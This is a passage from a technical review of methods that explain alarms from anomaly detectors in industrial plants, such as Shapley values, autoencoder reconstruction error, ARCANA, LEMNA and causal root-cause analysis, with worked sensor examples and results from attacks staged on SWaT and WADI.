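Their main case study is an office building in India. A commercial program predicted its power use from 12 inputs describing the weather and the time. The team had no access to the program's workings or training data and no obvious reference point, which ruled out integrated gradients and Shapley values. In one month of hourly records, the anomaly score rose sharply on 2 October and again on 18 to 20 October. For the second period, likelihood compensation picked out the time of day and the inputs that marked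 Saturdays and Sundays, meaning that the building had used power on a Thursday as if it were a weekend. LIME mostly showed the same weekly pattern whether or not anything was wrong.

Both 2 and 19 October were national holidays, and the program had no holiday calendar. The explanation saved the building's managers from looking for a broken air conditioner. But no input recorded holidays, so a person had to identify them as the cause. Two holidays in one building are also weak evidence for the method. The professionals who used the results valued them, but Idé and Abe did not measure whether these users reached correct diagnoses more often. Idé and Abe both work at IBM, which has since put the method into a product.

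For safety-critical use, the method's largest weakness is that it corrects only the inputs and assumes the observation is accurate apart from ordinary noise. If the flow meter is broken and the valves are fine, it will still produce corrections to the valves. Idé and Abe acknowledge that an observation with an error far outside the expected range makes the problem ill-posed for any method, including theirs. In a plant under attack, the attacker may have changed the observation itself.

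### Shapley values made for anomaly scores

Takeishi and Kawahara built a version of Shapley values that can attribute an anomaly to any reading, including the meter's, by changing what it means for a reading to be absent. To compute v(S), they hold the readings in S fixed and set the others to the values, within the neighbourhood of the original record, that give the lowest anomaly score. If the score stays high, the fixed readings must be anomalous among themselves.

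We can apply this to the two valves and the meter, with no limit on how far the readings can move. If any one or two readings are fixed, the rest can adjust until the score is zero. The score stays at 16 only when all three are fixed, so each reading gets a third of 16, about 5.3. This equal split is a fair summary of the evidence, since the three readings contradict one another and nothing in the record shows which is false, but it is not much help to an operator who has time to inspect only one.

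The method can do better with more readings, because there are more relationships to check. Takeishi and Kawahara tested it on six datasets with four detectors each, altering one value at a time, and compared it with integrated gradients and both versions of kernel SHAP. It came first or joint first in 15 of the 24 combinations. On the Musk dataset, with the statistical detector, it scored 0.95, against 0.32 for integrated gradients. But on heart data with 274 features, it scored 0.58 with that detector and 0.04 with one of the deep ones. For real anomalies, Takeishi and Kawahara had no record of which features were at fault, so they used the features that differed most between normal and anomalous records as a stand-in. The results on real anomalies were less consistent.

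When sensors are correlated, Shapley values can flag one that is not under attack. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8, attacked only the second, and used each sensor's Shapley value to decide whether it was under attack. As the attack grew, the probability of wrongly flagging the first sensor approached 1.

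For example, suppose both sensors normally read about 0, and the attacker moves the second to 5 standard deviations. Given that reading, the first sensor should be near 4, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Its true reading of 0 looks almost seven of those standard deviations too low, which raises its Shapley value. The second sensor's Shapley value is still about twice as large, so a ranked list would put the right sensor first. The error arises when an engineer treats every sensor with a Shapley value above a threshold as faulty.

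A simpler test, which compared each sensor only with its own normal range, did not flag the first sensor more often as the attack grew. Blum and colleagues also prove that when sensors are independent, the simple test and the Shapley test make identical decisions, so computing Shapley values adds nothing in that case. However, the simple test would miss a level sensor stuck inside its normal range.

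Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, use Shapley values more narrowly, to explain the values that an autoencoder rebuilds. They first pick the features that the autoencoder rebuilt worst. For each one, they run kernel SHAP on the rebuilt value to find which other features influenced it. They use the observed value only after this step, to sort those other features into ones that pushed the rebuilt value away from it and ones that pulled it closer.

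Their example is a large prescription of painkillers for a 30-year-old man. The network predicted a much smaller amount because he was young, had no other illnesses and had received a prescription five days earlier, although a recent car accident raised the prediction. A pharmacist can use this explanation to decide, for example, that the accident justifies the prescription. The Shapley values are still insensitive to the gap between the actual and predicted amounts, in Idé and Abe's sense, but they are suited to explaining why the model predicted a different amount.

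The team tried the method at a car manufacturer, where an autoencoder had flagged 114 of 15,000 warranty claims. In over 85 per cent of these claims, the first one to three features listed explained the anomaly, and the four experts interviewed said the display showed them where to start. The study had no comparison group without explanations. In a second test, on artificial data, one feature was always the sum of two others, and the team created anomalies by changing the sum. The method explained all but seven of 5,000 anomalies correctly, and using a larger set of reference records fixed those seven. But an explanation counted as correct if it named all three related features, although the team had changed only one, so the test shows that the method can find a broken relationship but not that it can identify the faulty reading.

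### Limits that better engineering will not remove

An operator may also want to know how the score would respond to a change, for example whether it would fall if a valve were opened slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, a large group that includes integrated gradients and SHAP, cannot reliably answer this. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

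The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Say the anomaly score is 3 at a reference reading of 0 and 10 at the actual reading of 50. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 7, whether the score is rising, falling or flat around 50. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs by showing how to construct a model with any given attribution and any given local behaviour. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of guessing the local behaviour better than a coin toss would.

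The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to behave this way, as ordinary neural networks are, and that the reference data include points outside the neighbourhood in question. It covers the worst case over all such models, so the methods might have done better on real networks. To check, the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing when used to tell whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

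The theorem leaves several options. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. Likelihood compensation falls outside the theorem because its corrections are in the units of the inputs and do not have to add up to a change in output. The most direct option is to change the input and run the model again. For example, an engineer can set a valve to 2 in the data and recompute the score to see whether it falls below the threshold. Answering many questions this way takes many runs, and changing one reading alone can produce a state that the plant could never be in. The result also shows only how the detector would respond, not how the plant would.

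*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a separate limit for inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as readings from two flow meters on one pipe. A network can rely mostly on either meter, and which one it favours may depend on the random numbers used at the start of training. A faithful ranking puts the favoured meter first, so it can change when the network is retrained, whereas a stable ranking has to stay the same. No ranking can be both faithful and stable and also put every pair of inputs in order, which the paper calls "complete". (Bilodeau's completeness is a different property, that attributions add up.) Computer-checked proofs support the result, which assumes only that retraining can reverse the order.

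That assumption often holds. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. They studied an input's overall importance to a model, so the theorem does not prove that the attribution for a particular alarm will flip. Still, a plant that retrains its detector every month should check whether the same alarm would have been attributed to a different sensor a month earlier.

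Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions, which brings the rate of reversals below 1 per cent. Interchangeable inputs then tie. However, this requires much more training, and the average no longer describes the one model that raised the alarm. For two meters on the same pipe, a tie may still be more useful than a ranking, because the operator then knows to check both.

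## Does reconstruction error point to the faulty part?

An autoencoder gives a separate reconstruction error for each sensor or pixel, so an engineer can take the largest error as the location of the fault and send somebody to check there, without choosing a reference point. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) describes a typical version, which ranks a cooling system's sensors by their errors and then uses a look-up table to identify the affected subsystem.

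This works only if the network rebuilds anomalies badly and the error stays on the faulty part. Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, writes both assumptions as formulas. If f(x) is the rebuilt version of an input x, and S is the set of its faulty components, then

f(x) = x exactly when x is normal, and

fᵢ(x) ≠ xᵢ exactly when component i is in S.

Ordinary training guarantees neither, because it lowers the error on normal inputs and leaves the network free to do anything with the rest.

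### Thermometers that normally agree

Suppose two thermometers in a tank always agree, and we record each reading as a difference from the usual temperature. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit can learn to reconstruct these readings perfectly. The encoder averages the two readings and the decoder outputs the average twice. This projects every pair onto the line where the readings are equal, so normal pairs such as (1, 1) come back unchanged.

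Now the first thermometer breaks and reads 4, while the other correctly reads 0. The average is 2, so the network rebuilds (4, 0) as (2, 2), and the working thermometer gets the same squared error, 4, as the broken one. No formula could tell which thermometer is broken from this reading alone, because a tank that had warmed by 4 degrees, with the second thermometer stuck, would also give (4, 0).

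If both thermometers read 100, the network rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly and raises no alarm, even though the tank is 100 degrees hotter than usual. It has learned to check whether the thermometers agree, which doesn't show whether the temperature is safe. A fixed limit on either thermometer would have caught the high temperature.

A third thermometer helps a little. If one fails and the readings are (3, 0, 0), the network rebuilds them as (1, 1, 1). The squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, so the largest is on the faulty thermometer. But if two fail together and the readings are (3, 3, 0), the network rebuilds them as (2, 2, 2). The errors are then 1, 1 and 4, so the largest is on the only working thermometer. With ten thermometers and one fault, the faulty one would have 81 times the error of any other, but few plants have ten thermometers in one tank.

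### How the error spreads in larger models

Process engineers ran into this problem long before deep detectors existed. Many of them monitor plants with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the flat sheet that best fits the normal data and projects each reading onto it, as the autoencoder does with its line. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013) call the spreading of error "smearing". They trace it to compressing many readings into fewer numbers and expanding them again, which mixes faulty readings with healthy ones. More closely correlated sensors tend to share more error.

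They simulated six sensors driven by three underlying quantities and added faults to two sensors at a time. The squared errors isolated the faults correctly in at most 7 per cent of cases. Checking how far each sensor was from its own average did much better.

Other formulas smear less. One multiplies each sensor's error by its distance from its own average. For (4, 0), the errors before squaring are 2 and −2, so the first thermometer gets 2 × 4 = 8 and the second gets −2 × 0 = 0. These scores are correct if the first thermometer is broken. But if the tank has warmed and the second is stuck at its average, they point to the working thermometer instead of the broken one. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues advise engineers to detect faults with all the sensors together and then check each sensor separately, unless they can give the model's components a physical meaning. Checking sensors separately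 also misses a sensor stuck at its average.

Deep autoencoders also spread a fault in one input across every output, because the deviation passes through the hidden layers. Roelofs, Lutz and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoder-based anomaly root cause analysis for wind turbines*, trained one on a year of data from a turbine with 55 measurements. They then added a steadily growing error to the wind-speed reading during a week with no recorded failures, so they knew where the fault was. Wind speed had the largest reconstruction error, but it was only slightly larger than the error for the temperature of a healthy generator bearing.

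Their remedy, ARCANA, looks for a small correction to the readings that would make the network rebuild them well. It minimises

(1 − α) · ½‖z − AE(z)‖² + α‖z − x‖₁,

where x is the actual reading, z the corrected one and AE(z) the network's rebuilt version of z. The first term is the error that remains after the correction. The second adds up the sizes of the changes, which favours changing only a few sensors, and α sets the balance between the two. The idea resembles likelihood compensation, but an autoencoder takes every reading as an input, so ARCANA can correct any of them. On the turbine, more than 80 per cent of the correction went to wind speed and less than 10 per cent to any other measurement.

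The method depends on faults being confined to a few sensors. Suppose the thermometer readings must be corrected until they fully agree. For (3, 0, 0), lowering the first reading takes a total change of 3 and raising the other two takes 6, so the method finds the broken thermometer. For (4, 0), correcting either reading takes a change of 4, so the method can't tell which thermometer is broken. For (3, 3, 0), the smallest correction raises the third reading by 3, so the method identifies the working thermometer as faulty. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that most failures have more than one possible explanation because the measurements are correlated.

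They also applied ARCANA to offshore turbines with about 250 measurements each. On one turbine, technicians had replaced part of the power converter, which changed the conductivity of its water. The raw errors pointed to the voltage of a power pack. ARCANA ranked water conductivity first, but conductivity accounted for only about 12 per cent of the total correction, so an engineer could easily have overlooked it.

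### Anomalies that leave no error

A spread-out error at least comes with an alarm. The reading (100, 100) doesn't, and Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder that compresses its input has such blind spots. Everything its decoder can produce lies on a flat sheet with as many dimensions as there are hidden units. When training succeeds fully, this is the same sheet that PCA finds. Let V be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one along the sheet. With the data centred on zero, the network rebuilds an input x as

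x̂ = xVVᵀ.

Any point on the sheet can be written as a = cVᵀ, where c is its list of coordinates. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix, the rebuilt version is

â = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so the error is zero whatever c is. The normal data cover only a limited patch of the sheet, while the sheet itself has no edge. We can therefore pick a direction that leads away from the patch and go as far as we like without any error.

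The proof doesn't carry over directly to non-linear networks, but we have good reason to expect something similar. Most of them use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far enough outside the data, units stop switching on or off, so the network is linear from there on. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on artificial two-column tables. One network reconstructed points well outside its training data better than much of the training data. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off at extreme inputs, mostly didn't do this. But when the normal data formed two clusters, the sigmoid network had low error in a band between them. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks.

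For images, they trained a network with two hidden units on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They then searched for hidden-layer values that the decoder turned into an image the network could rebuild. The search found a shape that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training digit. A network trained on 0s and 1s had a similar blind spot for a blend of the two.

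These images came from a deliberate search, so we can't tell from them how often a real defect would go unnoticed, though an attacker could run the same search. The blind spots depended on the choice of digits and on the random numbers used at the start of training, and some disappeared after one pass through the data and came back after the next. One suspicious region turned out to contain normal, slanted 1s. As with the striped digits, a detector can have this flaw and still test well, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots before relying on a detector.

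A high error can also mislead. Germano and Campelo (2026), in *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói*, trained an autoencoder on GPS records of bus trips in a Brazilian city, with hourly rainfall as one of 12 inputs. In one version of the data, it flagged 11.7 per cent of trips in the rain and 4.4 per cent of dry ones. It also appeared to detect a citywide disruption on 23 March. When they removed rainfall and retrained the network, the rates were 5.1 and 5.0 per cent, and the apparent disruption was gone. The high errors had come from the rainfall figures, which were hard to reconstruct, rather than from the buses' behaviour.

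### Too much capacity, or too little

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu et al., 2026) describes missed anomalies and false alarms as opposite failures of the same kind of network. For example, a plant might run pump A or pump B but never both. Its normal readings are (a, 0) or (0, b), which form two lines. A linear network that rebuilds both lines must also rebuild any sum of points on them, so it rebuilds (5, 5), with both pumps running, without error and misses the anomaly. The paper calls this "join blindness". A network with too little capacity may keep only what the normal states have in common, which in this plant is the point (0, 0), so it would flag any running pump as abnormal. The paper calls this "meet preference".

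Only a non-linear network can reproduce points on the two lines without also reproducing everything between them, and ordinary training does not reward this. Yamaç and colleagues therefore disturb normal inputs and train the network to produce an output that is close to the original and some distance from the disturbed version. They then train a second autoencoder on the first one's hidden layer to remove abnormal patterns that the first one kept.

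They repeated the experiment with 4s, 5s and 7s, using the other digits as anomalies, and measured the AUC, which is how often a random anomaly scored higher than a random normal image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The original network scored 0.866. Increasing the hidden layer from two units to nine raised this to 0.893. The new training objective raised it to 0.897, and the best full system reached 0.929. Much of the gain came from a larger hidden layer, although designers usually shrink that layer to stop a network from rebuilding anomalies.

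The gain was much larger on damaged photographs. After training on high-quality images, a plain autoencoder averaged 0.504 over 16 kinds and degrees of damage, while the full system averaged 0.941. The full system also did well on rain and underwater haze, which were not among the disturbances used in training. A variational autoencoder, a common type that adds randomness to the hidden layer, scored 0.133 on blur because it rebuilt blurred photographs better than sharp ones.

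The new training objective made the autoencoder reproduce normal images less faithfully. Its squared error on clean photographs was roughly 90 times that of the plain autoencoder. The method's guarantee also holds only for disturbances close to those that someone thought to include.

### What other remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a smaller hidden layer. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, prove that a network cannot learn to copy everything if its hidden layer is less than half the size of the layer before it. On one set of chest X-rays, shrinking the hidden layer from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUC from 0.605 to 0.729. On one set of brain scans, the best size was 32, with an AUC of 0.871, while a layer of 2 scored 0.473, worse than guessing. The team found these sizes by testing on images with known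 disease, but a detector meant for unknown faults has no such test set. The blind spots in the digit experiment also appeared with only two hidden units, so preventing copying is not enough to remove them.

A memory module stores typical normal patterns and makes the decoder build every output from them. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, adding one raised the AUC slightly on the same X-rays, from 0.675 to 0.696, but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.639 on another set of brain scans. Bouman and Heskes note that memory modules make networks harder to train and much worse at reconstruction in general.

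Another approach is to predict each value from earlier ones, as the water plant's detector does, so the network is never given the value it has to produce. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) uses this approach to prevent copying in detectors for software services. The approach doesn't prevent spreading, because a false reading still feeds into later predictions.

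Training on synthetic anomalies has improved fault location the most. Bauer pastes patches of unrelated texture onto normal photographs and trains the network to restore the originals. On the MVTec AD product photographs, the network reached an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.630 for a plain autoencoder. Average precision for individual pixels, which measures how well the highlighted area matches the defect, rose from 0.230 to 0.786.

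Bauer proves that an ideal network trained this way leaves normal pixels unchanged and replaces damaged ones with the average of what could normally be there. This suits a scratch on a bottle, because the surrounding glass shows what the scratched part should look like. It would not help with (4, 0), where nothing shows which thermometer to repair. The method also misses what Bauer calls logical anomalies, where every part looks normal but the arrangement is wrong. For some products, he had to remove cluttered backgrounds first.

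### Where the method works well

Reconstruction is now very good at detecting visible damage in standard product photographs. In *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection*, Zhang, Feng and Yang (2026) reconstruct the features that a pre-trained network extracts from an image, rather than the image's pixels. They argue that a deeper decoder reconstructs both normal and abnormal images better, so the gap between their errors hardly grows. To widen that gap, they stop the decoder from copying a patch's close neighbours and add capacity through a separate path that cannot copy local defects. A single model for all product types reached an AUC of 0.997 on MVTec AD, but only 0.876 on a collection of medical images. These figures measure how well the model detects defects, not whether its largest error is on the defect. An engineer can check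 the location by replacing the suspect region with normal content and seeing whether the anomaly score falls.

The best evidence from daily operation comes from district heating, where substations transfer heat from a city's network to individual buildings. In *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) collected data and service reports from 93 substations. Their preferred autoencoder detected 60 per cent of 55 faults before a customer complained, on average 3.9 days ahead. Of the events it flagged, 92 per cent were faults, but almost half of all the test events were faults. Real substations have only one or two reported incidents a year, so a much larger share of alarms would be false. The team also tuned the detector on the same events they used to test it.

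They applied ARCANA to three of the faults, and each time it ranked a useful measurement first. In one building without hot water, it picked out a temperature setting that had dropped to 10 °C because somebody had left the controller in night mode. In another, it picked out a flow that kept falling to almost zero, which is typical of the failing pressure regulator that technicians found. In the third building, which had no heating, 55 per cent of the correction went to the temperature at the top of the storage tank. The tank was cold because its charging pump had failed, so a technician still had to work back from the tank to the pump. Three examples are too few to establish how often the ranking is right, and attacks that change several sensors at once are a harder test.

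## Do explanations find the manipulated sensor in an industrial plant?

Roelofs and colleagues had three heating faults to check their rankings against. Staged attacks offer many more cases, because experimenters know which reading they falsified and can count how often an explanation points to it. Fung and colleagues, who traced the AIT504 alarm, used such attacks for the broadest direct test of attributions in industrial plants.

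Earlier results had looked good but covered very few attacks. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* used a few of the largest prediction errors to locate eight of ten attacks from the SWaT dataset, which contains 32. Hwang and Lee reported success on two attacks.

### Three plants and 156 false values

Fung and colleagues assembled 156 manipulations of single components. SWaT supplied 43 of them, and WADI, a related testbed for water distribution, supplied 24. The other 89 came from a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant. In each simulated run, the team moved one sensor or actuator by two to five standard deviations and let the rest of the plant respond. (An actuator is a part that acts on the process, such as a pump or a valve.)

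They trained five detectors for each plant. Two were statistical models that treat every component separately. The other three were neural networks that predict all the components together: a convolutional network, a GRU and an LSTM. The GRU raised the AIT504 alarm.

The simplest attribution method ranks the components by their raw prediction errors. The team compared it with eight others, of which a saliency map, SHAP and LEMNA did best in a preliminary test. The saliency map multiplies each input by the gradient of the total error. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LEMNA, designed for security software, fits a mixture of linear models to the network's behaviour around the input. SHAP and LEMNA can explain only one output at a time, so the team applied them to the component with the largest prediction error, which may itself be a symptom of the manipulation rather than its source.

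In the preliminary test, only one input was wrong and nothing else reacted to it. The team took a normal stretch of data, treated the network's prediction as the correct next state, and shifted one input. With the convolutional network on SWaT, ranking by raw error placed the shifted component about 16th on average. Saliency maps and SHAP placed it between second and third, and LEMNA about fourth. The more elaborate methods were clearly better than raw error under these clean conditions.

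For the real test, the team used AvgRank, which divides the manipulated component's position in the ranking by the number of components and averages the result over all attacks. Lower scores are better, and a random order would score about 0.5. In a plant with 51 components, a score of 0.2 corresponds to about tenth place.

### What the rankings showed when the alarm went off

The convolutional network did best of the five detectors. Its largest error was on the manipulated component in 40 of 103 detected cases, or 39 per cent. The rate was 30 per cent for the GRU, 24 per cent for the LSTM, and 18 and 8 per cent for the two statistical models. Even a list of ten components omitted the manipulated one in more than a quarter of cases.

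The statistical models probably did worst because they ignore the connections between components. If a false level reading makes a pump start, the pump's behaviour is abnormal compared with its own history, even though the pump is responding correctly to the reading.

The more elaborate methods lost the advantage they had shown in the preliminary test. For the convolutional network, raw error had an AvgRank of 0.187 at detection, compared with 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for saliency maps. Raw error also ranked first for the other two networks. On average, an operator using SHAP would have had to search further down the list to find the manipulated sensor than one using raw error.

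### Too early or too late

Part of the reason is that the GRU raised its alarm more than 100 seconds after the false AIT504 reading began, and the explanation methods received the 50 seconds of data just before the alarm. That window missed the reading's jump to 16. By the time it started, the false reading had settled and the plant had responded by shutting down its reverse-osmosis sequence, so the data showed many other components drifting.

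A very early alarm has the opposite problem. If the detector fires five seconds into an attack, 45 of the 50 seconds in the window are normal, so there is little evidence to base an attribution on.

Fung and colleagues sorted the detected attacks by how long the alarm took. These are the AvgRanks for the convolutional network:

| Alarm after the attack began | Attacks | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
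|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 seconds | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50–99 seconds | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 seconds or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

According to the study, early and late alarms both make attributions worse, but these figures suggest that early ones do more harm. All four methods performed worst when the alarm came within 50 seconds, as half of the alarms did. Saliency maps and SHAP also did worse on late alarms, as the AIT504 case would suggest, but raw error and LEMNA did best on them. Each row also covers different attacks, so some of the gap may come from how hard those attacks were to attribute, and the middle row has only ten.

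The team then gave every method a window that began exactly when the attack did. LEMNA improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the convolutional network and from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU, and became the best method for all three networks. Raw error hardly changed. No operator could choose this window during an attack, because only the experimenters know when the attack starts.

With the same ideal window, LEMNA worked about as well on attacks the detector had missed (0.106) as on those it had caught (0.112). Raw error was much worse on missed attacks (0.334), as expected, because the errors had been too small to raise an alarm. So the network's behaviour can contain useful information about a manipulation even when its anomaly score stays low. Fung and colleagues suggest using attributions after an incident, when engineers can search the plant's stored data and try different windows. The engineers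 would still need a reason to look at that hour of data, and if two windows gave different rankings, they would have to decide which to believe.

### Valves, small changes and patient attackers

The results also varied with the type of component. With the ideal window and the convolutional network, raw error had an AvgRank of 0.162 for manipulated sensors but more than 0.3 for actuators. LEMNA scored 0.085 for sensors and 0.034 for actuators that can take a range of settings, such as a valve that can be 40 per cent open. It scored 0.291 for actuators with only a few states, such as a pump that is on or off.

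The likely reason is that the methods treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale. SWaT records a pump's state as a whole number, but a pump is either on or off, so a gradient with respect to that number has no physical meaning.

Small manipulations were harder to attribute than large ones for every combination of method and detector. Operators need more help with the small ones, since they can often spot a reading 30 standard deviations from normal themselves. Attacks on several components at once were also harder to attribute. LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.070 when the attacker changed one component and 0.252 for several.

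An attacker who knows this can deliberately make the explanation worse. Most attacks in the public datasets replace a reading with a constant. In the simulated chemical plant, the team also tried raising a reading gradually until it reached the same false value. The convolutional network took about 20 minutes to detect the gradual attacks and a little over three minutes to detect the constant ones. LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.117 to 0.551, slightly worse than a random order. Raw error, the simplest method, held up best, rising from 0.075 to 0.147. The comparison covers only five sensors because the team needed cases that all three networks detected in every version.

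Since different methods suited different components, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. For a sensor, the combined score is

s = s_error + s_saliency + s_LEMNA,

and for an actuator it is

s = s_error + β(s_saliency + s_LEMNA),

where β gives the two more elaborate methods extra weight. Each score is first put on a common scale. With β = 2.5, the combination beat each of the three methods at most points in time, and it did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. An operator could use it without knowing when the attack began, at the cost of a short wait. However, the team chose the weight and the delay by comparing results on the same attacks, so a new plant might need different values.

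### How wrong can a useful list be?

The seven people whom Fung and colleagues surveyed also rated imaginary versions of the alarm screen. Each version listed a certain number of a plant's 34 components and left out the manipulated one at a stated rate. A rating of 1 meant "not at all useful" and 5 meant "extremely useful". The average ratings were as follows, with the share of attacks missed in brackets:

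| Components listed | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 components, which always includes the manipulated one, scored 2.43. The high error rates roughly match those of raw error on SWaT with the LSTM, and the medium ones match those of the combined method. On this evidence, the best method tested would be slightly to moderately useful.

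The study concludes that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 components. Ratings rise with the length of the list, but the error rates fall at the same time. Where the error rates are equal, longer lists have no clear advantage. At a 10 per cent error rate, lists of five components were rated 4.14 and lists of twenty 3.14. At 20 per cent, lists of two and ten were both rated 2.86. The respondents may have wanted fewer misses. They may also have judged each error rate against the others offered for the same list, since 10 per cent was the best option for five components but the middle one for twenty.

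Seven respondents are too few to settle this. Most worked in security or engineering, and only one described their role as supervising operators. They rated how useful a list sounded without using one to find a fault. One respondent wrote that the right length "depends on the needed follow-up testing effort", which seems sensible, since checking ten readings on a screen takes a minute but checking ten valves on foot could take all afternoon.

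### Adding pairs of components

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, repeated part of this test with the same kind of LSTM and the same measure. They argue that SHAP and LEMNA do poorly because they score components one at a time, although a pump and a level sensor make sense only together. Their alternative is a factorization machine, a model that companies use to recommend products. It makes slightly altered copies of the input, as LIME does, and fits

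ŷ = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ.

The weight wᵢ is the effect of component i alone, and the last sum adds an effect for each pair. Fifty-one components form 1,275 pairs, too many to estimate separately from limited data. The model instead gives each component a list of ten numbers, vᵢ, and calculates a pair's weight by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

On SWaT attacks that changed several components, the new method lowered the AvgRank to 0.154, from 0.189 for SHAP and 0.201 for LEMNA. It ranked a manipulated component first in 25 per cent of cases instead of 10, but the detector had caught only eight such attacks. Over all the SWaT attacks, the new method did worse than SHAP, at 0.338 against 0.291, and every method ranked the right component first in fewer than 7 per cent of cases. The comparison left out raw error, which had been the best single method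 at detection time in the earlier study.

SHAP and LEMNA ranked the manipulated component first in about 70 per cent of single-component attacks on WADI, and the factorization machine did so in 56 per cent at best. The same methods had managed about 6 per cent on SWaT, a similar plant. Results depended far more on the plant and the attacks than on the choice between SHAP and its rivals, so a vendor's figures from one site are a poor guide to performance at another.

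The pair weights also have no direction. A large weight for a pump and a level sensor shows the operator that the prediction depends on both together, but not which one disturbed the other.

### Separating a cause from its effects

Causal methods use a map of which components affect which. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that the most abnormal value is not always the root cause.

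In a simple example, a river has two gauges. The downstream flow Y is the upstream flow X plus the water N that joins in between. We measure each as a difference from its usual level, in units that give X and N a standard deviation of 1. If X and N are uncorrelated, Y has a standard deviation of √2. One day X is 2 and N is 1, so Y is 3, or 2.1 standard deviations above normal. The downstream gauge therefore looks slightly more abnormal than the upstream one, which is 2 standard deviations above normal, although most of the extra water came from upstream.

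Janzing and colleagues score a value by how rarely normal data are at least as extreme:

S(y) = −log P(a normal value is at least as extreme as y).

This gives 3.1 for the upstream gauge and 3.4 for the downstream one. They then score each value again, given the values of its direct causes. If X is 2, a downstream flow of 3 requires only an ordinary inflow of 1, so the downstream score drops to 1.1. The upstream gauge has no recorded cause, so it keeps its score of 3.1 and becomes the main suspect.

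The method uses Shapley values to divide the downstream score of 3.4. A downstream flow this extreme normally has a probability of 3.4 per cent. Fixing the upstream flow, X, at 2 raises that to 16 per cent, and also fixing the inflow, N, at 1 makes it certain. In the other order, fixing N first lowers the probability to 2.3 per cent, and fixing X then makes it certain. Averaging the contributions over the two orders assigns 2.7 of the score to the upstream flow and 0.7 to the inflow. *Causal Structure-Based Root Cause Analysis of Outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) tests the approach in simulations and applies it to extreme river flows.

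In the AIT504 attack, such a method could give the shutdown a low score, because a salt reading of 16 is supposed to cause one. The reading itself would get a high score, because nothing upstream explains it. Raw errors don't distinguish the two. But the undisturbed data may contain no such shutdown to learn from, so an engineer might have to add the rule from the plant's control program.

The method needs a complete causal map that remains valid during the anomaly. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) proposes methods meant to need less, since an engineer often has only one example of the fault. One uses the map to pick the component whose anomaly score rises most above that of its most abnormal direct cause. Another needs no map and lists the components with the highest scores. The justification is that an anomaly rarely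 causes a much stronger one. Janzing and colleagues had proved that if one value has a score of at least c, the probability that a related value scores c + Δ or more is at most e^(−Δ). For Δ = 3, that limit is about 5 per cent. In the river example, the list would put the downstream gauge first and the true cause second.

Industrial plants add a further difficulty because their controllers create loops. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses a SWaT attack that holds the level reading of the first tank at a false low value, so that the tank overflows. The level reading affects the inlet valve, and the valve affects the level. The river method can't represent this loop because its map does not allow a component to affect itself through others. Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, allow loops and don't require a map, but they assume linear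 relationships and a strong disturbance. Even under these assumptions, their method yields only a shortlist of the true root cause and any of its direct causes that share a loop with it. For the overflowing tank, the shortlist could include both the level sensor and the valve, but narrowing 51 candidates to two would still be a great help.

### New tests on the same plant

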